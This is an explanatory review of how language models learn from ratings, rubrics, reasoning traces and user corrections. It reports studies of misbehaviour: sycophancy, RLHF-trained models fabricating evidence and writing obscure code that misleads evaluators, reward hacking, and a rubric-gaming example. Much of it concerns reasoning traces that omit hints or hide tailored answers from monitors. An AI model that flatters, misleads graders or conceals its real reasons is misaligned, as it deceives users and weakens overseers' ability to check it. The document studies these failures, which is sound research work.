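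A model trained to take corrections well may also be easier to mislead. Klissarov and colleagues note that their method might encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user regardless of the facts. Their teacher could see the solution and commented only on wrong answers, so the student had little chance to learn when to reject a comment. A useful test would be to tell the model that a correct answer is wrong and reward it for keeping that answer.

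## Learning from ratings and rubrics

Correcting a model requires finding the mistake and knowing how to repair it, but a person can say which of two answers is better without noticing that either is wrong. Researchers call training on these comparisons reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It usually uses a reward model.

### From comparisons to a reward

Raters often record how strongly they prefer an answer. Lambert describes scales with five or eight steps between "A is much better" and "B is much better", which developers commonly reduce to the name of the winner before training. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and the Bradley-Terry model turns the gap between two scores into a predicted preference:

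$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to both scores changes nothing. Training lowers the loss −log *P*, where *P* is the predicted probability of the answer the rater chose. The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen answer one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower. Each record shows only which answer won, but disagreement between raters gives some information about the strength of the preference. If 73 of 100 raters choose A, the best-fitting gap is about 1 in A's favor.

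The language model then trains to raise its reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia work from the ideal solution to this problem:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here π_base is the model before this training, and β measures how strongly the training favors high rewards. Suppose a user writes, "I think 1 is prime, so the primes below 20 add up to 78." Before training, the model agrees 20% of the time and otherwise corrects the user. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 73% of the time, its reward is one point higher. After training, the model will agree 40% of the time if β is 1 and 83% of the time if β is 3. If raters preferred the correction by the same margin, a β of 3 would reduce agreement to about 1%.

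The effect also depends on how often the model agreed to begin with. A model that initially agreed in only 0.01% of its answers would agree in only 0.2% after the strongest of these pushes towards agreement.

### The case that ratings teach approval

Critics argue that this training teaches a model to win approval instead of being right. Raters have limited time and information, so they miss some errors. Training favours whatever raises ratings, so it can reinforce persuasive mistakes as well as better answers.

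There is good evidence that raters respond to visible features other than quality. Lambert's list of known biases includes length, formatting, the opening words of an answer, and a preference for agreement. That preference leads to sycophancy, which can take the form of flattery as well as agreement. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues found raters in a public Anthropic dataset were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs.

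Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models pick up this taste, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring answer made the outcome more sycophantic as the number of answers to choose from grew, while on the rest it made the outcome less sycophantic. This supports the premise that optimisation favours whatever raises ratings, but it also means that corrections scored higher on most questions.

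An agreeing answer can win most of its comparisons and still get a lower reward than the average correction. Suppose it competes with ten different corrections. It wins 60% of its comparisons with nine of them but only 2% with the tenth, which is unusually clear. The agreeing answer wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its score ends up slightly below the corrections' average because the Bradley-Terry model adds up log-odds, and the one large loss counts for more than the nine narrow wins combined.

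### Did training make evaluators accept more errors?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of the whole argument in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The first model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage available, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. Evaluators were paid more for correct judgements and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

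For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One imitated human judgements of similar arguments, and the other learned from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models. For programming, they had noticed that evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong answers accepted before training (%) | Wrong answers accepted after training (%) |
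|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward for this task | 6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Correctness barely changed; *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a drop of 1.8 points with the general reward. The last two columns cover only questions that both versions got wrong, so the differences there don't come from the trained models failing on different questions. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort either.

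Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the trained version's fabrications were more believable and its arguments more consistent. The trained programming model wrote programs that were hard to follow, so evaluators relied on their own tests, and its faulty programs could pass all of them. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and its remaining errors misled people far less often.

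The experiment had serious faults, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code for the reading task had cut the stories very short. They estimated that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the story. The model had little chance to learn the right answers, and the reward models could not detect its errors, so training could mainly improve how convincing its arguments sounded.

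Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and complete stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer improved at the expense of correctness. They then cut the stories again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward hacking did not return, so the missing text was probably not the only cause of the original result.

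Wen, the paper's first author, replied that human judges in earlier work had also lacked the full text, but those judges had other help, and the paper did not mention the restriction. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, whose code had also cut off about a third of the problems. The evaluators did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, but the experiment is weak evidence that ordinary preference training has this effect. It is better evidence of what can happen when judges lack the information they need to check an answer, a realistic worry for work that takes hours to check.

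*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern on other tasks. After preference training, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating. On one test, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true statements chosen to mislead.

### Where sycophancy enters training

Two studies from late 2026 suggest that much of the sycophancy in language models arises before preference training, which many researchers have blamed for it. The problem came to public attention in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering.

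*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic responses after supervised fine-tuning and then after preference training.

| Behaviour | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer under pressure | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
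| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Protects the user's self-image | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The answers raters chose scored higher on an internal measure of sycophancy than the answers they rejected, so the preference data was biased towards sycophancy. But the models saw 7 to 43 times as many examples in supervised fine-tuning, and those examples were about as sycophantic on average.

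This doesn't entirely rule out human preferences as a cause. Stronger models that had already undergone preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning text, so raters' tastes could have entered through that text. Yang and colleagues could not trace this influence because the stronger models' training methods are secret.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) separate two behaviours that earlier studies often lumped together. The first is being more likely to choose an answer when the question comes with a claim that it is right. Every pre-trained model they tested did this, and these models gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. The second behaviour, giving way when a user objects, has a different origin. Pre-trained models mostly kept their answers when a user replied, "Are you sure?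 I don't think that's right", but every model with post-training gave way more often than its pre-trained version. The habit was already present after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2.

Counting how often a model changes its answer can be misleading, because the count also depends on how firmly the model held the answer. Yao and colleagues measure firmness as the gap in log-probability between the model's answer and the one the user suggests. A suggestion that shrinks this gap by 2 overturns an answer that leads by 1.5 but not one that leads by 4. Post-training made the gap two to twenty times larger. A post-trained model can therefore look more independent than its pre-trained version even though the same suggestion shifts the gap just as much. It will also hold on to its wrong answers more firmly.

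The mixed results fit Shapira and colleagues' theory, in which sycophancy rises or falls depending on whether agreement or correction earns more reward. They fit less well with the claim that human ratings are the main source of sycophancy. Ratings can make sycophancy worse, but fixing only the ratings would leave most of it in place.

### Repairing the reward

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a model agrees with a false claim. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement. In the primes example, where every agreeing answer earns one point more than every correction, that penalty is exactly 1. The model would still agree 20% of the time, as it did before preference training, because the penalty removes only what that training adds. The method requires a program that can recognise agreement reliably, and a model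 in training may learn to agree in ways the program misses. The team did not test the penalty, though earlier researchers had reduced sycophancy with a similar one.

A cheaper change would be to stop people from rating answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that a rater who shares the misconception in a question will tend to prefer the answer that confirms it, and that the person who wrote the question is more likely to share it. Lambert mentions the same concern but notes that separating the two roles is difficult in a long conversation, because the person has to choose an answer before writing the next message.

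### DeepSeek's limits

To avoid reward hacking, DeepSeek's engineers did more to limit the use of their reward model than to repair it. They kept it out of reasoning tasks and used it only for the last 400 steps of R1's training. *DeepSeek-R1* gives an example of reward hacking from one run, in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's score on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell.

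They also tried to remove some known biases from the comparisons by varying the order of the two answers, discarding pairs with nearly equal scores, and making sure that preferred answers were not longer on average than rejected ones. The judge was another DeepSeek model, so a model trained on these comparisons learns to produce answers that the judge rates highly, and learns human preferences only indirectly.

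With these limits in place, the final stage improved R1's results in general conversation without the fall in programming. Its score on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers to everyday requests, rose from 62.1% to 87.6%. On Codeforces, it went from beating 92.1% of human participants to beating 96.3%. The same stage included reinforcement learning with automatic checks, which may have kept its programming from getting worse. Part of the AlpacaEval gain may come from a style that language models tend to rate highly.

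### Writing the criteria down

Expert rubrics are meant to help graders catch errors they would otherwise miss. A rater with three minutes may miss a dangerous omission in medical advice. A physician who has thought about the question beforehand can write a criterion for that omission, and a less expert grader can then check for it.

A rubric also makes scores more consistent. People who give a single overall rating use the scale differently and tend to drift towards the middle, as *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* points out, and detailed guidelines for each aspect of an answer reduce these differences. A person or another model decides which of the expert's criteria an answer meets. A simple way to turn the decisions into a reward is

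$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where *w* is the number of points for a criterion and *s* is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a parent writes that their two-month-old has a temperature of 38.5 °C. A fever at that age needs urgent medical attention. Answer A explains the danger clearly but suggests waiting until tomorrow. Answer B says only, "Take her to hospital now." Answer C says to get help now and explains why, but then adds that most fevers pass and that waiting until morning is usually fine.

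| Criterion | Points | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get medical help now | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Explains that a fever at this age can mean a serious infection | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Uses plain language | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score | 10 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

If each criterion counted equally, A and B would tie at two out of three. The weights record the physician's view that the advice matters more than the explanation. With preference comparisons, raters could convey this only through many separate choices, and hurried raters might well prefer A's fuller answer.

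Answer C shows how a model can game a rubric. It gets full marks on every criterion, although its last sentence could persuade the parent to wait. If these were the three attempts in a GRPO group, their advantages would be −1.22 for A, 0 for B and +1.22 for C, so training would reinforce the contradictory answer most strongly.

The physician could add a criterion that deducts six points for suggesting a delay. The scores would then be −0.2 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.4 for C, and the advantages would be −1.34, +1.07 and +0.27. Training would now reinforce B most, but it would still reinforce C a little. The deduction works only because someone thought of this failure. Experts can add more criteria as they read what the model writes, much as DAgger's expert labels the situations the learner reaches.

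Wen and colleagues' programming experiment in effect tested a two-item rubric, since programs were rewarded for passing two simple tests. Evaluators' approval rose by 14.3 points, while correctness hardly changed. More criteria would have made it harder to raise approval without improving correctness, but the grader may also be unreliable, like the DeepSeek proof verifier that could report nonexistent faults and still receive full reward.

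Results outside mathematics and programming are encouraging but uneven. Rubric rewards contributed to the gains on health and science tasks in *OPD Before RL*. In Mendes and colleagues' healthcare test, where the rubric was only extra text for the teacher, gains on some criteria and losses on others cancelled out in the total score. Scores for each criterion show such changes, so they are worth keeping even when training needs a single number.

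### Why automatic checks still lead in reasoning

Reinforcement learning for reasoning runs for thousands of steps, so a model has a long time to find any weakness in its reward. A program that checks a final answer against the known one has few such weaknesses, but a reward model learns its standards from a limited set of examples. DeepSeek's 66,000 comparisons included no reasoning questions. Its engineers also cite the computing power needed to retrain a reward model each time the language model learns to exploit it. For tasks without a reliable check, such as writing, they relied mainly on supervised examples and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

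Automatic checks can't grade problems that have no short answer to compare, so developers have started to use judgement for them. For R1's second round of fine-tuning, DeepSeek included problems that its rules could not grade. Another model compared each solution with a reference answer, following a written standard that covered both the reasoning and the conclusion. DeepSeek used these judgements to select solutions for the training data, but not as rewards. For DeepSeekMath-V2, the company used its verifier's grades as rewards for proofs, the kind of learned reward for reasoning that it had avoided in R1.

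A model's other behaviour can also change during training that checks answers automatically. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the largest late rise in OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, after preference training had ended. Those rewards depended on whether answers were correct, and did not discourage the model from agreeing with users on questions that have no correct answer.

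## Whether the written reasoning shows how the answer was reached

People who correct, rate or edit a reasoning trace often treat it as a record of how the model reached its answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which the trace is such a record. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four conditions for it. Each step must make a difference to the answer, so a step fails if it could be replaced by its opposite without changing the answer. The answer must depend on the stated reasons and not on something else. The trace must include every important cause of the answer. The steps should also be sound, although Barez and colleagues apply this condition less strictly because a model may really have reasoned badly.

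A reasoning trace is faithful if it describes what decided the answer, even if it leaves out other things that happened inside the network. A model that counts 1 as a prime, writes that it did so and answers 78 has therefore described its reasoning faithfully, even though that reasoning contains a mistake.

### A clear trace with a hidden cause

Suppose a file attached to the primes problem contains the line "Answer key: 77". A model that would otherwise have answered 78 takes 77 from the key, then writes a short trace that lists the right primes. An annotator rewrites the trace in clear first-person prose, as DeepSeek's annotators did with some of R1's training examples: "I'll start with 2, because 1 isn't prime. That gives me 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19, which add up to 77."

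The new version is readable, its steps are correct, and a student could learn from it. It is still unfaithful, because the model would have answered 41 if the answer key had said 41. The annotator sees only the trace, so they can't detect this. A model trained on the edited version learns to give the same kind of explanation whether or not it worked out the answer.

Barez and colleagues describe a real case much like this one. Researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4, and the model wrote a derivation in which an intermediate value of 0.8 led to 4. An analysis of the network's internal activity showed that the model had worked backwards from 4 to get 0.8, which makes that value much like the forced steps in rewritten expert solutions.

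The unstated cause of an answer can also be a sound method. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku partly relied on something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. Human writing contains many such explanations, so the model could have learned to explain addition this way separately from learning to add.

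Many researchers nevertheless rely on traces as explanations. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning, and in 21.7% of them a central claim depended on the trace reflecting the model's real computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

### Planting a hint

To test faithfulness, researchers usually plant a cause themselves and check whether the model reports it. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, they assume that the hint caused the change and look for an acknowledgement in the trace:

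$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{switched answers whose traces acknowledge the hint}}{\text{all switched answers}}$$

If a hint changes 40 answers out of 100 and the traces for 10 of those 40 acknowledge it, the rate is 25%. The 60 answers that didn't change are left out.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports on a 2025 Anthropic study that used six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning traces that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a longer trace is not necessarily more faithful. Models that learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for a higher reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

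Young then ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning traces in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little relation to model size. It varied greatly with the kind of hint.

| Source of the suggested answer | Traces that acknowledged it (%) |
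|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5 |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9 |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9 |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7 |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4 |

Models acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules most often and social pressure least often. Young cites a similar finding by Cornish and Rogers, that R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A reader who checks traces for signs of cheating may therefore overestimate how faithfully the traces reflect ordinary influences.

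R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the two studies used different methods to judge acknowledgement. In a companion study, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), three methods of judging the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%, and the results for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, differed by more than 30 points. Comparisons within a study are more reliable than any single percentage, though some models' rankings also depend on the judging method.

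### Influences that arrive through tools

AI agents get much of their information from emails, files and web pages that they open with tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning traces report the influence of such information. They used 15 open-weight models, including the recent DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. One question concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model also received evidence of the user's political views. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the views, and it came either in the user's message or through a tool.

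A trace counted only if it recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user's views, not if it merely mentioned them. All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the evidence came through a tool rather than a message, and also when they had to infer the preference. The difference between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

A model that seldom tailors its answers has little to hide, so Gema and colleagues also calculate how often it does so without recording the decision:

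$$H = F(1 - V)$$

*F* is the share of answers that follow the user's preference, and *V* is the share of those answers whose traces record the decision. If *F* is 50% and *V* is 60%, then 20% of all answers follow the preference but have traces that don't record the decision. In every model, this share was 3 to 21 points higher for evidence that came through a tool.

Telling the models to name the source of all relevant information narrowed the difference in seven of the 15. In four of those seven, the difference narrowed mainly because unrecorded tailoring became more common when the evidence was in the user's message.

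Gema and colleagues then had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, try to spot tailored answers. Its scores were between 0.71 and 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Seeing the trace as well as the conversation and final answer raised its score by at most 0.02, even when the trace came from a very capable model.

Anthropic assesses its Claude Opus 4.8 model more favourably, calling the model's written reasoning "a good reflection of its subsequent behavior". But written reasoning can predict what an agent will do next without giving the real reason for it.

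### Omitting a cause without inventing one

A trace that leaves out a hint can still be partly accurate about how the model reached its answer. Suppose a user suggests that the primes below 20 add up to 78. The model looks for a way to support this, writes that 1 is prime because it has no other divisors, and reaches 78. The trace leaves out the user's suggestion, but the mistake about 1 may still have been part of how the model reached 78.

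Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse such incomplete traces with unfaithful ones. They took traces that had failed a hint test, replaced each with three dots and had the model answer again. In many of their tests, more than 20% of the answers changed, and in one, 60% did. Where the answer changed, the original trace had influenced it even though it didn't mention the hint. They also found that part of a hint's effect can pass through a trace that never mentions it.

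They also sampled many traces for the same question. With a professor's hint, Gemma 3 4B had nearly a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two models stayed below 50%. With hints in metadata or visual markers, extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that many omissions are due to selective reporting, but someone who reads only one trace may still see one that leaves out the hint.

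The dots test also has limits, because even an invented derivation can affect the answer once the model has written it. An effect on the answer therefore doesn't prove that the trace truthfully describes how the model reached it. These experiments do show that calling traces mere decoration goes too far.

### Training on traces that belong to other problems

If a model learns from the meaning of worked steps, giving it steps from the wrong problem should not help. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantics* with mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. They trained small models from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with a correct route and a record of how A*, a standard search algorithm, had found it. The record listed the squares A* considered, with the distance already travelled and an estimate of the distance left. A program could check every line, which is not possible with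 ordinary prose.

They then trained another model on the same mazes and routes but shuffled the search records, so that each maze came with a record of a search through a different maze. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 test mazes that each model solved.

| Test mazes | Trained without traces | Correct traces | Traces from other mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type as in training | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
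| Long corridors with few branches | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Caves with loops | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |

The model trained on shuffled traces never wrote a valid trace for a maze it solved, yet it did about as well as the model trained on correct traces. On mazes that needed longer searches than any in training, even the model trained on correct traces wrote a valid trace for only about half of its correct routes. In a model trained on a different type of maze, reinforcement learning that rewarded correct routes raised accuracy on that type from 56.2% to 89.1% but lowered the validity of its traces from 81.1% to 43.4%.

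Shuffling only a few of the traces lowered accuracy, but accuracy recovered as the shuffled share approached 100%. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), the same research group suggests that a consistent pattern in the traces may matter more than their meaning. This would also fit Du and colleagues' suspicion about the mixed styles of their human-written solutions.

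*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a study of pre-trained models, likewise found that wrong examples and missing reasoning keywords made little difference, but the structure of the trace was critical. However, structure isn't entirely separate from meaning, since a model that learns to put "So I need another approach" after a failed attempt has learned something about what the words are for.

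### Where the content does matter

The maze results show that a model can benefit from the form of its training traces without learning what they mean. The results don't show that all models learn this way, because a program wrote the traces and the models had never learned from ordinary language. Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pre-trained model, and describe the results as largely consistent with the others, but they caution that its unknown pre-training data and training methods could have affected the outcome.

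The content of the written reasoning probably matters more when a problem is too hard to solve without writing down intermediate results. A network may add 36 and 59 without writing anything down, but a long calculation needs written partial results for later steps to use, and an error in one of them will usually make the answer wrong.

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, found evidence for a related use of content in artificial puzzles that apply several operations to a string of text. Models did best on new combinations when the worked examples had covered all the basic operations and the models then practised unfamiliar combinations through reinforcement learning. If the researchers left an operation out of this practice, exercises on that operation alone did not repair the gap, and the model had to practise using it with others. If the worked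 examples had lacked the necessary operations, the models would have had less to recombine during reinforcement learning.

The closest evidence from hard, realistic problems comes from Mendes and colleagues, whose model learned from rewritten expert reasoning but not from its own justifications of the correct answers. The two had much the same form, so the content probably made the difference. The misconception experiments also suggest that content matters, since models learned more reliably from faulty steps than from wrong answers. The most direct test would be to repeat the maze experiment with human solutions to hard problems, which none of these studies did.

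### How human taste shapes the trace

People's preferences about how reasoning should sound can make a trace easier to read without making it more faithful. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) warn in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* that R1's human-like patterns may come partly from how its training data was selected and corrected. In one of their examples, R1 is asked how many bolts of fibre a robe needs if it takes 2 bolts of blue and half as much white. R1 writes, "I'm not super confident with these kinds of problems", finds the answer, 3, and then checks the same interpretation several times. The problem is trivial for R1, so the remark is poor evidence that it was uncertain. Editors who favour traces that sound careful can encourage this style, much as raters can encourage answers that win approval.

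A rule that the trace must stay in one language has a similar effect. DeepSeek measured a small drop in performance with its rule, which suggests that the rule changed more than the wording, but this doesn't show whether the new text matched the computation any better. A model could also keep working in the same way and only report it in the required language.

Some developers show users a summary instead of the full trace. A good summary normally omits whatever seems irrelevant to the argument, which could include a passing reference to an answer key. Final answers often omit such references too. In a rough keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young sees this as systematic suppression, but it may reflect the convention that an answer should be short and stick to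 the subject.

Guan, Wang and colleagues warn in *Monitoring Monitorability* that traces may not remain useful for detecting misbehaviour under different training procedures. In general, rewarding or penalising the trace itself can make it less informative about how the model reached its answer.

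## Corrections from users after release

Users of a released model mostly react to its answers, since many see only a summary of its reasoning or none of it. Unlike annotators, who correct a model to improve it, users correct it to get a usable answer, and they stop once they have one or when continuing no longer seems worth the trouble.

Ongoing feedback is evidence of a reply's quality from what the user does after receiving it. It takes several forms, all of which can be misleading.

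| Feedback | What it can show | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rating (thumbs up or down) | Whether the user liked the reply as a whole | People may like a reply that is wrong |
| Edit | Exactly what the user changed | The user may have changed plans |
| Rephrased request | The first reply probably missed the point | The user may want something new |
| Complaint | What was wrong, and sometimes how to fix it | The user may be mistaken |
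| Silence | Very little | The user may be satisfied or may have given up |

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of the messages opened a conversation, 40% made a new request, 27% repeated an earlier request with feedback, and 5% repeated one without feedback. Thanks and praise made up only 1.25%, partly because satisfied users tend to leave. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages contained feedback.

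These figures depend on a broad definition of feedback. For example, a request for 20 more summer-camp themes, this time creative ones, counted as feedback, though it may not have been a complaint about the first 20. *UPSHIFT* (2026), which uses a person's past follow-ups to steer a model without changing its weights, also warns that a follow-up may continue the task instead of revising the reply.

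Even a real correction may apply to only one person. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is adding a requirement rather than pointing out a mistake. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had a language model decide which corrections in real conversations should apply to everyone who asked the same question, and it accepted only 47.9% of them.

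### How one complaint becomes a training signal

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes, "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The model replies, "YES, water is wet," and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only."

A thumbs-down would give the whole reply one low score, so training would discourage the acceptable "YES" along with the rest. The complaint contains enough information to separate them. Jin and colleagues' method would have the model write a better reply, "YES", and train it to prefer that to the original. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method goes back over the original reply and gives each token its own advantage:

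$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here *x* is the conversation before the reply, *y* the reply and *o* the user's next message. If the model gives "YES" a probability of 90% without the complaint in its context and 95% with it, the advantage is about +0.05. If it gives the comma after "YES" a probability of 80% without the complaint and 5% with it, the advantage is about −2.8. Training therefore barely changes the probability of "YES" and strongly lowers that of the comma, so the model should then stop at "YES" even when nobody has complained.

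### Pairing the reply with a rewrite

Jin and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, call their approach reinforcement learning from human interaction. ChatGPT had written the replies in WildChat, so they first replaced these with replies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model they wanted to train. They kept the users' messages, so some complaints may refer to faults the new replies don't have.

Whenever a user had given feedback on a reply, Llama was told to revise the reply to follow it, without mentioning the feedback or making the reply much longer. A reward model scored both versions, and the researchers discarded any rewrite that scored below the original. A language model also summarised each user's earlier messages as a "persona", a list of up to five points about how that person liked to be answered.

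The remaining pairs went into direct preference optimisation (DPO), a way to train on comparisons without reinforcing sampled answers through a reward model. For each pair, training lowers

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x, p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x, p)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x, p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x, p)}\right]\right)$$

where *y*⁺ is the rewrite, *y*⁻ the original reply, *p* the persona and π_ref a frozen copy of the model from before training. This is the Bradley-Terry loss, with β times each log-ratio as the reply's score and σ as the function that turns a gap in scores into a probability. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the predicted chance that the rewrite wins is 50%. If β is 0.1, raising that chance to 75% means making the rewrite about 59,000 times more likely relative to the original than it was at the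 start. That is less drastic than it sounds, because the change can build up over hundreds of tokens.

Most requests get no useful follow-up. For each of these, the model wrote 64 replies, and a reward model given the persona chose the best and worst as a pair.

The table shows how often each version of Llama beat ChatGPT's original reply, with OpenAI's o3 model judging as the user would. It also shows each version's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0.

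| Training | Beat ChatGPT's reply (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 20.9 |
| Rewrites made without the user's feedback | 46.3 | 34.7 |
| Rewrites guided by the user's feedback | 52.0 | 35.2 |
| Best and worst of 64, general reward | 47.9 | 77.0 |
| Best and worst of 64, reward that uses the persona | 51.3 | 77.9 |

Rewriting without any user feedback produced nearly 14 of the 19.5 points gained in the first column. Adding the feedback contributed almost 6 points there but only half a point on AlpacaEval. The feedback came from real users' continuing conversations, and it seems to help mainly with what users want in that setting.

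No public dataset contained real users' corrections of answers to hard reasoning problems, so Jin and colleagues simulated them. They took 10,000 faulty solutions from Lightman and colleagues' step-labeled data and generated comments that located the mistake without fixing it, such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error." After training on the resulting rewrites, Llama's average on four tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. Scores also rose outside mathematics, from 26.3% to 33.1% on GPQA and from 44.9% to 50.1% on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning in many subjects.

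This is encouraging, but the comments came from paid labellers' judgements, and real users would often point to the wrong step or to none. Jin and colleagues also compare the result only with the untrained model, not with one trained on rewrites made without the comments, so it is hard to tell how much the comments contributed.

### Rereading the reply in hindsight

Kleine Buening and colleagues use a form of self-distillation in which the extra context is the user's next message and an instruction to use it as a guide. The method needs no rewrites, message classifier or reward model.

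They trained on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a feedback-rich subset of WildChat, and then repeated the experiment with 14,000 random WildChat conversations. Older OpenAI models had written the replies, so the training was off-policy. The table gives scores as percentages.

| Test | Qwen3-4B, before → after selected | Qwen3-8B, before | After selected | After random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
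| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
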